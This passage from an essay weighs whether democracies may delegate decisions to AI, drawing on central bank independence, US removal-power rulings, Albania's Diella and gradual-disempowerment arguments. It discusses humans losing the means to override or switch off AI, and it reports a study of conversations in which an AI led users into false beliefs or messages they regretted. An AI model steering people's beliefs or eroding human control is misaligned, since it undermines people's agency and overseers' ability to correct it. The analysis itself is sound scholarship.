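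Later studies made the link look weaker. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and low inflation, so independence may not be the cause. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they allowed for other factors, such as openness to trade. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled dozens of studies and found that publication bias had exaggerated the effect, though some of it remained. Alex Cukierman and colleagues (1992) found that inflation in poorer countries was related to how often the central bank governor was replaced, not to the governor's legal independence.

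Central bank independence probably reduces inflation, but nobody knows by how much. Central banks are therefore weaker evidence that unelected experts get good results than people often assume.

### Conditions for handing over power

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone extended the argument from central banks to regulators in the 1990s. Elected politicians have short horizons and can't bind their successors, so investors and the public have little reason to believe their long-term promises. A regulator outside their daily control can make such promises credible. But Majone limited this to policies that aim to make society as a whole better off. He thought decisions that mainly take from one group and give to another need a majority's consent and should stay with elected politicians. He also thought regulators need a narrow legal objective in addition to expertise, and must give reasons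 that a court can review.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out stricter conditions in *Unelected Power* (2018). Elected politicians should delegate to an expert body only if they can state a clear goal, if the public's preferences about it are fairly stable, and if they would otherwise be tempted to break their commitments. They should keep the big choices about values and who gains and loses. The law should limit the body's powers, and the body should publish the principles it follows and enough information for a legislature to judge both its performance and the arrangement itself. The legislature must be able to change or end the arrangement.

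The Bank of England comes close to this. The finance minister sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank's committee sets the interest rate. The Bank publishes the committee members' votes and reasons, and the governor has to write an open letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point.

Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 allows the Treasury, after consulting the governor, to give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that they are "required in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". It must do this by an order laid before Parliament, which lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. A government can therefore override the Bank only openly and for a short time, which makes the power a poor tool for winning an election. No government used it in the Act's first 25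 years.

Even monetary policy doesn't fit the conditions perfectly. A rise in interest rates helps savers and hurts people with mortgages, so a central bank is always moving money between groups to some extent.

### Trust after the inflation of 2021 to 2023

In 2022, inflation reached 9.1% in the United States, 10.6% in the euro area and 11.1% in Britain, although all three central banks were aiming for 2%. Wars and broken supply chains caused much of it, but many economists also thought the banks had raised rates too late. Public trust in the banks fell. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 36% of Americans had confidence in the chairman of the Federal Reserve, down from 58% in 2020. In the Bank of England's August 2023 survey, satisfaction with its work was the lowest since the survey began in 1999.

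Legislatures mostly left monetary policy delegated to central banks. In December 2023, New Zealand's parliament removed its central bank's employment objective and told it to concentrate on stable prices, but still let the bank set interest rates. By then, inflation had fallen a long way in all these economies. Supporters of delegation can argue that elected politicians would have done worse, which is plausible but impossible to check. The episode suggests that an expert body can miss its goal badly for two years and keep its mandate, at least if people can see who set the goal and how to change it.

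### Who may dismiss an expert

The more serious challenge to expert bodies came from a dispute over who controls them. In the United States, Congress had allowed the president to remove members of many agencies only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Donald Trump dismissed dozens of these officials after returning to office in 2025, including Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

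On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*, and that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of agencies at will. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who use executive power because only then are they "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". His argument rests on the Constitution's text, structure and history, so it would apply even to an agency with an excellent record.

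The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. On the same day as the FTC ruling, the justices voted 5–4 to reject Trump's effort to immediately remove Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, as Deccan Chronicle's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Powers, Shields Federal Governor Cook* (2026) reports. Trump had cited allegations of mortgage fraud, which Cook denies. No president had removed a Federal Reserve official since Congress created the bank in 1913, according to South China Morning Post's *Supreme Court rejects Trump's bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026).

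Cook keeps the job while the case continues. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' legal protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". But Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow, finding only that the administration had not let Cook argue against the dismissal. The three dissenters in the FTC case asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

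Roberts wants officials to answer to voters through an elected president who can dismiss them at any time. Tucker wants them to answer to a legislature that sets their goal and can end their mandate, but not to a politician who can dismiss them for an unwelcome decision. Both want elected politicians to keep control, but they disagree about how quickly those politicians should be able to use it.

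Power can also be harder to take back than to delegate. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a law reclaiming what Congress delegated to the agencies, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto. Gorsuch and the dissenters also suggested that Congress might never have given the agencies so much power without the protection the Court has now removed.

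### From expert bodies to AI

The argument from expert bodies to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Democracies can legitimately delegate some decisions to expert bodies.
2. This is legitimate because expert bodies get better results than elected politicians would.
3. AI would get better results than expert bodies.
4. So democracies can legitimately delegate these decisions to AI.

The second premise relies on output legitimacy alone, meaning that good results are enough to justify delegating a decision, and neither Majone nor Tucker accepts this. A central bank that hit its target every year would still fail Tucker's conditions if it kept its reasons secret and no parliament could overrule it. If results were the whole justification, the Bank of England would have had trouble defending its mandate in 2022, when inflation was more than five times the target.

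A defender can repair the argument by saying that good results make delegation worthwhile and the other conditions make it acceptable. Delegation to AI would then be legitimate if AI both got better results and met the same conditions.

The third premise also needs care, because the original problem with politicians was temptation, not lack of skill. Suppose an AI system forecasts inflation perfectly, but the finance minister can have it adjusted before an election. Firms and unions will expect this, and inflation will return to β. The defender can reply that a program fixed by law would be harder to pressure than any governor, since nobody can threaten it with dismissal or offer it a job.

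Economists have had a simple program of this kind for decades. In 1993, John Taylor published a formula that roughly matched the Federal Reserve's recent decisions:

interest rate = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*g*,

where *g* is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 4% and *g* at zero, the rate should be 7%. Central banks consult such formulas, but a committee still decides. Taylor himself advised against following the formula mechanically, since it can't allow for events like the stock market crash of 1987. In 2015, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Federal Reserve publish a rule and explain any departure from it. The bill never became law, and it too would have let the committee depart from the rule.

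This reason for keeping a committee would weaken if an AI system could respond to a crash as reliably as the committee does. But the committee's members differ from a machine in other ways too, and greater accuracy would not remove all of these differences.

Members of parliament can ask a central bank governor why rates rose, compare the answer with the published votes, and ask again next month. An AI system could answer more questions, with more patience and detail, but its answers would need to describe what actually produced the decision. Better methods for looking inside AI systems might show whether they do, but a better record on inflation wouldn't. A fair objection is that governors also rationalise their decisions, and parliaments can't look inside a governor's mind.

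Central bankers can lose their jobs and reputations, and Tucker relies partly on their wish for public esteem to keep them faithful to their mandate. A machine has no career to lose, but a machine that reliably pursued its legal goal wouldn't need that motive. This difference would matter less as AI improved, provided someone could show that the machine would keep pursuing the goal. Switching a machine off is legally simple, since it has no contract and no right to a hearing, but it may be hard in practice if the central bank has dismissed its economists and nobody is left who can set an interest rate. The Treasury's power to direct the Bank of England would then be of little use, because the Treasury would have nobody to advise it on what directions to give.

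Central bankers are citizens who live under the rates they set, and a court can convict them if they take bribes. Greater accuracy would not put a machine in that position, although a legislature could make the institution that runs it liable. The difference matters more if people should be subject only to decisions by their fellow citizens, as role-reversibility implies. Someone who cares only about results can accept a liable institution instead.

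Finally, expert bodies act slowly and in one field. The Bank of England's committee normally sets its rate eight times a year, so people have weeks to object before the next decision. A general-purpose AI could set interest rates, license medicines and award contracts every minute. Better AI makes this difference larger, because each success is a reason to use it in another field. If several agencies used copies of one model, a single supplier could influence all of them. The law could prevent much of this by limiting a system to one goal and eight decisions a year. The case for AI would then be closest to the case for a central bank, but the AI would lose the advantages of speed and breadth.

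### Albania's AI minister

Awarding public contracts seems a promising task to delegate, because the goal of getting good value from a qualified bidder is fairly clear and politicians are tempted to favour their friends. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister and take over all decisions on public tenders, making them "100-percent corruption-free". MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) gives the stated purpose as removing people from the bidding process.

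Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Its legal position as a minister was weak from the beginning. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that the constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the decree appointing the cabinet left Diella out and instead made Rama responsible for the virtual minister's "establishment and functioning".

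Rama later described a much smaller role for Diella. At the launch of a platform for start-ups, he said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" (Euronews Albania, *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*). In Berlin, he said of the planned system that "the final decision should belong to people" (Tirana Post, *Rama from Berlin*). The Albanian Government's profile of Diella describes work on public services and digital documents but doesn't mention tenders. In February 2026, IT expert Besmir Semanaj said there was no public evidence that the chatbot had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

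By then prosecutors were investigating the state agency that built and runs Diella. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They had indicted nobody by mid-August, and the tenders in question don't include Diella's development. The government has said Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it had still not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders. In September, Rama continued to promote Diella at the United Nations as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

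Diella may have done some good. Jakes reports in the *New York Times* that people now apply online for documents they used to pay bribes for, and that Diella would soon summarise bids to help assess which bidder is best qualified. The article also cites experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations who credited Diella with more efficient and impartial procurement decisions. That claim is hard to reconcile with the lack of evidence that Diella was making or shaping any such decisions. Jakes also notes that nobody can measure its effect on corruption.

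The Albanian case therefore provides almost no evidence about how well an AI system would award contracts, but it is more useful as a test of the conditions for delegation. Nobody published a law setting out Diella's goal, its criteria or a losing bidder's right to appeal. Diella was also not independent of the prime minister, whose government was supposed to be giving up control. In Diella's first weeks, Kayser-Bril warned in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a system that nobody can audit could make corruption easier, because officials could favour a bidder through the code or the training data without leaving a trace. Honest officials, published criteria and outside auditors might have fixed these problems, but a more accurate model would not have.

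### What elected people kept

When governments made central banks independent, they moved interest-rate decisions from elected politicians to other people. The precedent therefore supports removing elected politicians from individual decisions more than it supports removing people altogether. Anyone who uses it to justify an AI central bank must also claim that the people who set rates mattered only for the results they produced.

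When elected politicians handed interest rates to expert committees, they kept control of the goal, the limits and the override. If an AI system replaced the committee under the same statute, humans could keep the same powers, and using them might take very little time. In Britain, the finance minister restates the inflation target about once a year. That could be enough for someone who values human involvement only for instrumental reasons, as long as the people who hold the remaining powers are able to use them. They would need economists who could tell when the AI was going wrong and set interest rates without it for three months.

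The law could also make it easier to take the power back. Under an ordinary delegation, the machine keeps the power until a majority, or possibly two-thirds of each chamber in the United States, votes to end it. A parliament could instead let the delegation expire every five years unless members voted to renew it. They would then have to examine the machine's record and publicly justify another term, and if they couldn't agree, the decision would return to people.

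## When intrinsic and instrumental views of human agency agree and when they part

An instrumentalist, who values human involvement only for its results, might be content to let an AI system set interest rates as long as a parliament kept control of the system. Someone who also values human agency for itself might still want people to set the rates, unless they did it much worse than the AI.

The earlier inequalities give a simple model of when the two views would recommend the same thing. Let *I* be the instrumental benefit of involving people, *C* the value of the better results forgone by involving them, and *w* the extra weight an intrinsic view gives to their involvement. An instrumentalist keeps people involved while *I* > *C*, and someone with an intrinsic view does so while *I* + *w* > *C*.

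Suppose *w* is 3 and the machine keeps improving:

| Stage | *I* | *C* | Instrumentalist | Person with an intrinsic view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 2 | Keeps people involved (10 > 2) | Keeps people involved (13 > 2) |
| Later | 4 | 5 | Removes them (4 < 5) | Keeps people involved (7 > 5) |
| Later still | 1 | 8 | Removes them (1 < 8) | Removes them (4 < 8) |

The two views disagree only while *C* exceeds *I* by less than 3. If that difference grows by 1 a year, the disagreement lasts three years, and if it grows by 6 a year, six months. When machines improve quickly, people with different values may therefore disagree only briefly before they all recommend ending human involvement.

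But the difference may stop growing. If *I* settles at 4 and *C* at 5, the disagreement is permanent. If *I* settles at 6 and *C* at 5, both sides will always want people involved. If no improvement in results could ever outweigh human agency, *w* is in effect infinite, and the two sides disagree permanently once *I* falls below *C*.

### Can better results outweigh human agency?

Purves and colleagues, like Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, accept that better results could outweigh their intrinsic reasons, so their *w* is finite. Susienka's position sounds closer to an absolute requirement.

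Many people seem to have absolute objections to automating some kinds of work. Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. For another 12%, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people found automation morally repugnant however well the machine performed.

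For the remaining 30% or so of occupations, people didn't support automation even with better and cheaper AI, but they didn't treat it as off limits either. Their *w* for these jobs may be finite but larger than the improvement they imagined.

The survey may overstate how many people hold an absolute view. Respondents weren't told how much better the AI would be, so they didn't have to choose between a human childcare worker and, say, the lives of a hundred children.

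### When institutions no longer need people

The model's three stages assume that *I* falls towards zero. The benefit of error correction does fall as errors become rarer, and the contribution of legitimacy probably levels off. But one instrumental reason for human involvement may become stronger as machines improve, because it concerns power and not error. Kulveit and colleagues set it out in 2025 in their argument about gradual disempowerment, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Who's in Charge?*. It runs roughly as follows:

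1. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers.
2. People can withhold their work, so institutions have had to serve them to some extent, even when the people in charge didn't care about them.
3. Once machines do this work better and more cheaply, institutions no longer need people for it.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have fewer ways to make them do so.
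5. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others. People without wages, for example, have less money to support a political campaign.

The argument holds even if machines never make mistakes or seek power. If a general orders troops to fire on a peaceful crowd, human soldiers may refuse, but a perfectly obedient robot army would fire. As the robots improve, the general needs fewer human soldiers, and their refusal matters less.

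This reason supports keeping people in work that institutions depend on, or giving them legal powers with a similar effect, such as votes and vetoes. It doesn't support every form of human involvement. If a law requires a clerk to approve a machine's decisions, the office still doesn't need the clerk's work, so the clerk could put little pressure on it by striking.

A government might also keep people in work to protect their wages. In an economic model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a government that wanted to maximize wage growth would eventually automate more slowly than technology allowed, because full automation would rapidly reduce workers' share of income.

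### Who would lose power?

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely result is that a few people become very powerful, not that everyone loses power. The author also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. The author guesses that if AI does what people intend, a loss of power by all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what they intend.

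This objection makes little difference to most people. They would lose their influence either way, so they would still have an instrumental reason to keep institutions dependent on them. Ownership may also protect people less than wages do. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on courts and police to protect those investments.

Defenders of the argument add that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king doesn't decide how to spend them. But English kings noticed they were losing power and fought to keep it, and one was executed. Oil-rich states are perhaps a closer comparison, since their governments depend less on their citizens' taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Well-established laws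 and habits may therefore protect people for decades after a government stops needing their money, though Norway still needs its citizens' work.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI really pursued human interests, it could be "a grave mistake not to hand over control" to it. This instrumentalist view shows that the argument from power depends on what AI would do with the power. If institutions run by AI served people well without needing them, an instrumentalist would no longer have this reason to keep people involved.

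### When separate decisions add up

A hospital might stop requiring doctors' approval because the regulator would notice if the hospital's AI system got worse. The regulator might then replace its own inspectors with AI because doctors would complain if anything went wrong. A medical school might cut its training in diagnosis because doctors rarely diagnose any more. Each decision is reasonable as long as the other safeguards remain, but together they could leave nobody able to notice a mistake or take over from the AI.

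Suppose 20 government agencies could each save $5 million a year by dismissing the staff who know how to work without AI. As long as at least eight agencies keep such staff, the government can detect and reverse a serious fault shared by all the AI systems, which is worth $200 million a year. The first 12 agencies to dismiss their staff save $60 million a year and do no harm. The thirteenth saves another $5 million but eliminates the $200 million benefit, though its own accounts look the same as those of the previous 12. If all 20 dismiss their staff, they save $100 million a year and lose $200 million.

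In practice, nobody would know that the critical number was eight. An instrumentalist therefore has reason to want someone to review such decisions together and stop them with a margin to spare. But this reason supports keeping only enough people to notice and reverse mistakes. Someone who values agency for itself might want people involved in all 20 agencies.

Knowledge can disappear in a similar way, as Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show with an economic model. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and also adds a little to what doctors know in general. If AI solves the case, the patient benefits but the doctor adds less to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version. If *G* is the stock of general knowledge, *e* is people's average effort,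 *λ* is how much effort adds to the stock and *δ* is the share of it that people lose each year, next year's stock is

(1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*.

The stock of knowledge stops changing when *G* = *λe*/*δ*. If *λ* and *δ* are both 0.1 and effort *e* is 1, the stock settles at 1. If good AI advice leads people to reduce their effort to 0.4, the stock eventually falls to 0.4, and the AI's advice gets worse too because it relies on the same knowledge. Each doctor who relies on the AI benefits immediately and hardly affects the stock. In Acemoglu and colleagues' full model, if people reduce their effort sharply enough, AI accuracy above a certain threshold can make society worse off.

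Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how sharply people reduce their effort when AI improves. They also criticise the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is increasingly doubtful now that AI systems do original research. They cite a study in which the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved their discussions elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of sharing what people learn always help, so keeping people in every decision isn't the only remedy.

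*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the same pattern in government. Each time officials bypass human judgment to save time, people lose some of the expertise they would need to contest the machine's decisions, until rebuilding that expertise costs more than any institution will pay. In Sahoo's simulations, this point comes after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on modelling assumptions and are not a forecast. Sahoo would require people to deliberate on the most important choices, "not because humans are better optimizers" but because they lose the ability if they don't use it. That reason is instrumental, and it would apply even if the machine currently made no mistakes.

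### Why an instrumentalist might wait

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a machine is as good as it seems. If it is, removing people from a decision would bring a benefit of 1 unit a year for ten years. If it isn't, removing them would do 4 units of harm a year. One more year of testing, with people still involved, would show whether the machine is as good as it seems.

| Choice | Expected result |
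|---|---|
| Remove people now, and bring them back after a year if the machine is bad | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 = 8.6 |
| Remove people now, with no way to bring them back | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 |
| Test for a year, and then remove people only if the machine is good | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

An instrumentalist who expects the machine to do better than people can still agree to wait before removing them if the removal can't be reversed. In that case waiting is best, even though removing people now is better than never doing so. If people can come back, it is best to remove them now.

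Waiting is worthwhile here only because the test reveals the truth. If the year of testing revealed nothing and the people then left anyway, the expected result would be 4.5, worse than removing them at once. Once the machine had passed the test, the instrumentalist would have no more reason to wait, while someone with an intrinsic view might still object to removing the people.

A central bank that has dismissed its economists has little use for a legal right to take decisions back from a machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three ways to make it easier to stop using a machine: independent backup systems, rehearsed procedures for switching over, and people who keep their expertise. An instrumentalist might prefer to pay for these instead of keeping people involved in every routine decision.

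Reversibility also matters to another objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that society can deal with a gradual loss of influence as it happens, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. This is a good reason not to settle every rule now, but it assumes that people will still be able to notice the problem and act on it. Many separate decisions might by then have removed their means of doing so.

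### Who knows what people want?

Even a very capable AI has to know what people want before it can serve them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ask whether people will still need to oversee AI once it is better than they are at judging other AI systems' work. In their fact-checking experiments, an AI system was right 87.7% of the time, and accuracy rose to 91.3% when people decided the cases it was unsure about, using evidence it had found. That advantage may not last, but Jain and colleagues also argue that people will remain "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. They add that human values keep changing, so AI will need to keep consulting people.

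People are by definition more accurate than machines about some kinds of preference, but not all. If a patient decides to have an operation, her decision settles what she has chosen, and no machine can know better. But she can only predict whether she will be glad of it a year later, and people are often wrong about their own future feelings. A machine with records of thousands of similar patients might predict this better. Jain and colleagues accept that AI may become quite good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar situations, but they think it is unlikely to do this well in completely new ones without asking anyone.

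Suppose a machine could predict patients' choices correctly 99.9% of the time. An instrumentalist would probably still ask each patient before an operation, because asking takes a few minutes and a wrong operation is a serious harm. Someone who values agency for itself would ask even if the machine were never wrong. On this view, the patient's consent gives the surgeon permission to operate, and a correct prediction that she would consent does not.

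The two views differ more about decisions that people make together. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate the result of a yes-or-no referendum to within about three percentage points. If referendums served only to find out what voters want, an instrumentalist could replace most of them with small surveys, and a good predictive machine might need even fewer answers. It would still need some answers to check that its predictions remained correct. But everyone else would lose their vote, which someone with an intrinsic view would mind even if every prediction was right.

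A machine could also make its predictions more accurate by changing what people want. So even an instrumentalist has a reason to limit the machine's influence on how people form their preferences.

### What people already hand over

Sharma and colleagues examined how far people already let AI shape their beliefs, judgments and actions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the AI, or let it take actions that should express the user's own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship. The stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, though this is a loose test because the scale had only four levels.

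| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, followed by health and by society and culture, at about 5% each. They occurred in less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of use. People thus seem most likely to hand over too much to AI when making decisions about their own lives.

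They often like doing so. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. But approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. Some had sent messages the AI wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the models had changed or because different people were leaving ratings.

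Many regrets would not appear in these data, because each conversation was analysed separately and users may never have told Claude about them. Because the study is about individuals, it provides only indirect evidence on whether institutions are coming to need people less. More capable models have since replaced several of those studied.

An instrumentalist would object to the false beliefs and the regretted messages, and would expect a more truthful and perceptive AI to cause fewer of them. But suppose an AI writes all of a man's messages to his girlfriend, the relationship goes well, and he never regrets using the AI. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, this does not disempower him if the messages fit his values. Someone who values agency for itself might still think he has given up something important.

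### Which decisions will divide the two views first?

*I*, *C* and *w* vary with the kind of decision, so in the same year the two views could agree about medical scans but disagree about courts.

| Kind of decision | As machines improve | Size of *w* | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as reading a scan | *I* falls and *C* rises | Small | Both views soon remove people |
| Judicial, such as deciding a benefits appeal | *I* falls and *C* rises | Large | The two views part early |
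| Personal, such as whether to have an operation | *I* stays high and *C* stays fairly low | Large | Both views let the person decide |
| Constitutional, such as who may change an AI system's goals | *I* may rise and *C* stays fairly low | Large | Both views keep people involved for a long time |

Friis and Riley's survey of how morally repugnant people found the use of AI in different occupations gives a rough idea of how *w* varies. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports its scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, as 2.17 for file clerks and 2.54 for biostatisticians, but 5.62 for administrative law judges, who hear disputes such as benefits appeals. So in technical work, most people with an intrinsic view would probably give up human involvement soon after the instrumentalists did.

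The two views are likely to part first over routine judicial decisions. Many of these depend on checkable facts, such as whether a claimant earned more than the legal limit, so a government could show that a machine was more accurate than a judge. A judge's mistakes also harm people other than those who would choose to keep the judge. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* suggests that if AI judges become demonstrably fairer, it may be untenable to leave many judicial decisions to "error-prone humans". Yet many people would still want a human judge. Letting a machine decide first and a person hear appeals could be a compromise, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks every judgment should come from a fellow citizen.

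In personal decisions, both views usually favour letting people choose for themselves. They are more likely to conflict over someone who happily lets an AI run their life. An instrumentalist would see no problem if the results were good, while someone who values agency for its own sake might worry but also hesitate to overrule the choice.

The two views should agree longest about constitutional decisions. These are rare, so involving people is a relatively small burden, and a mistake could be impossible to reverse. The argument from power is also strongest here. But instrumentalists might eventually let AI make these decisions too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* opposes preventing AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that it is deeply aligned with human interests. If a government acted on that view and gave up the power to change the AI's goals, people who valued human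 agency for itself might be unable to get it back.
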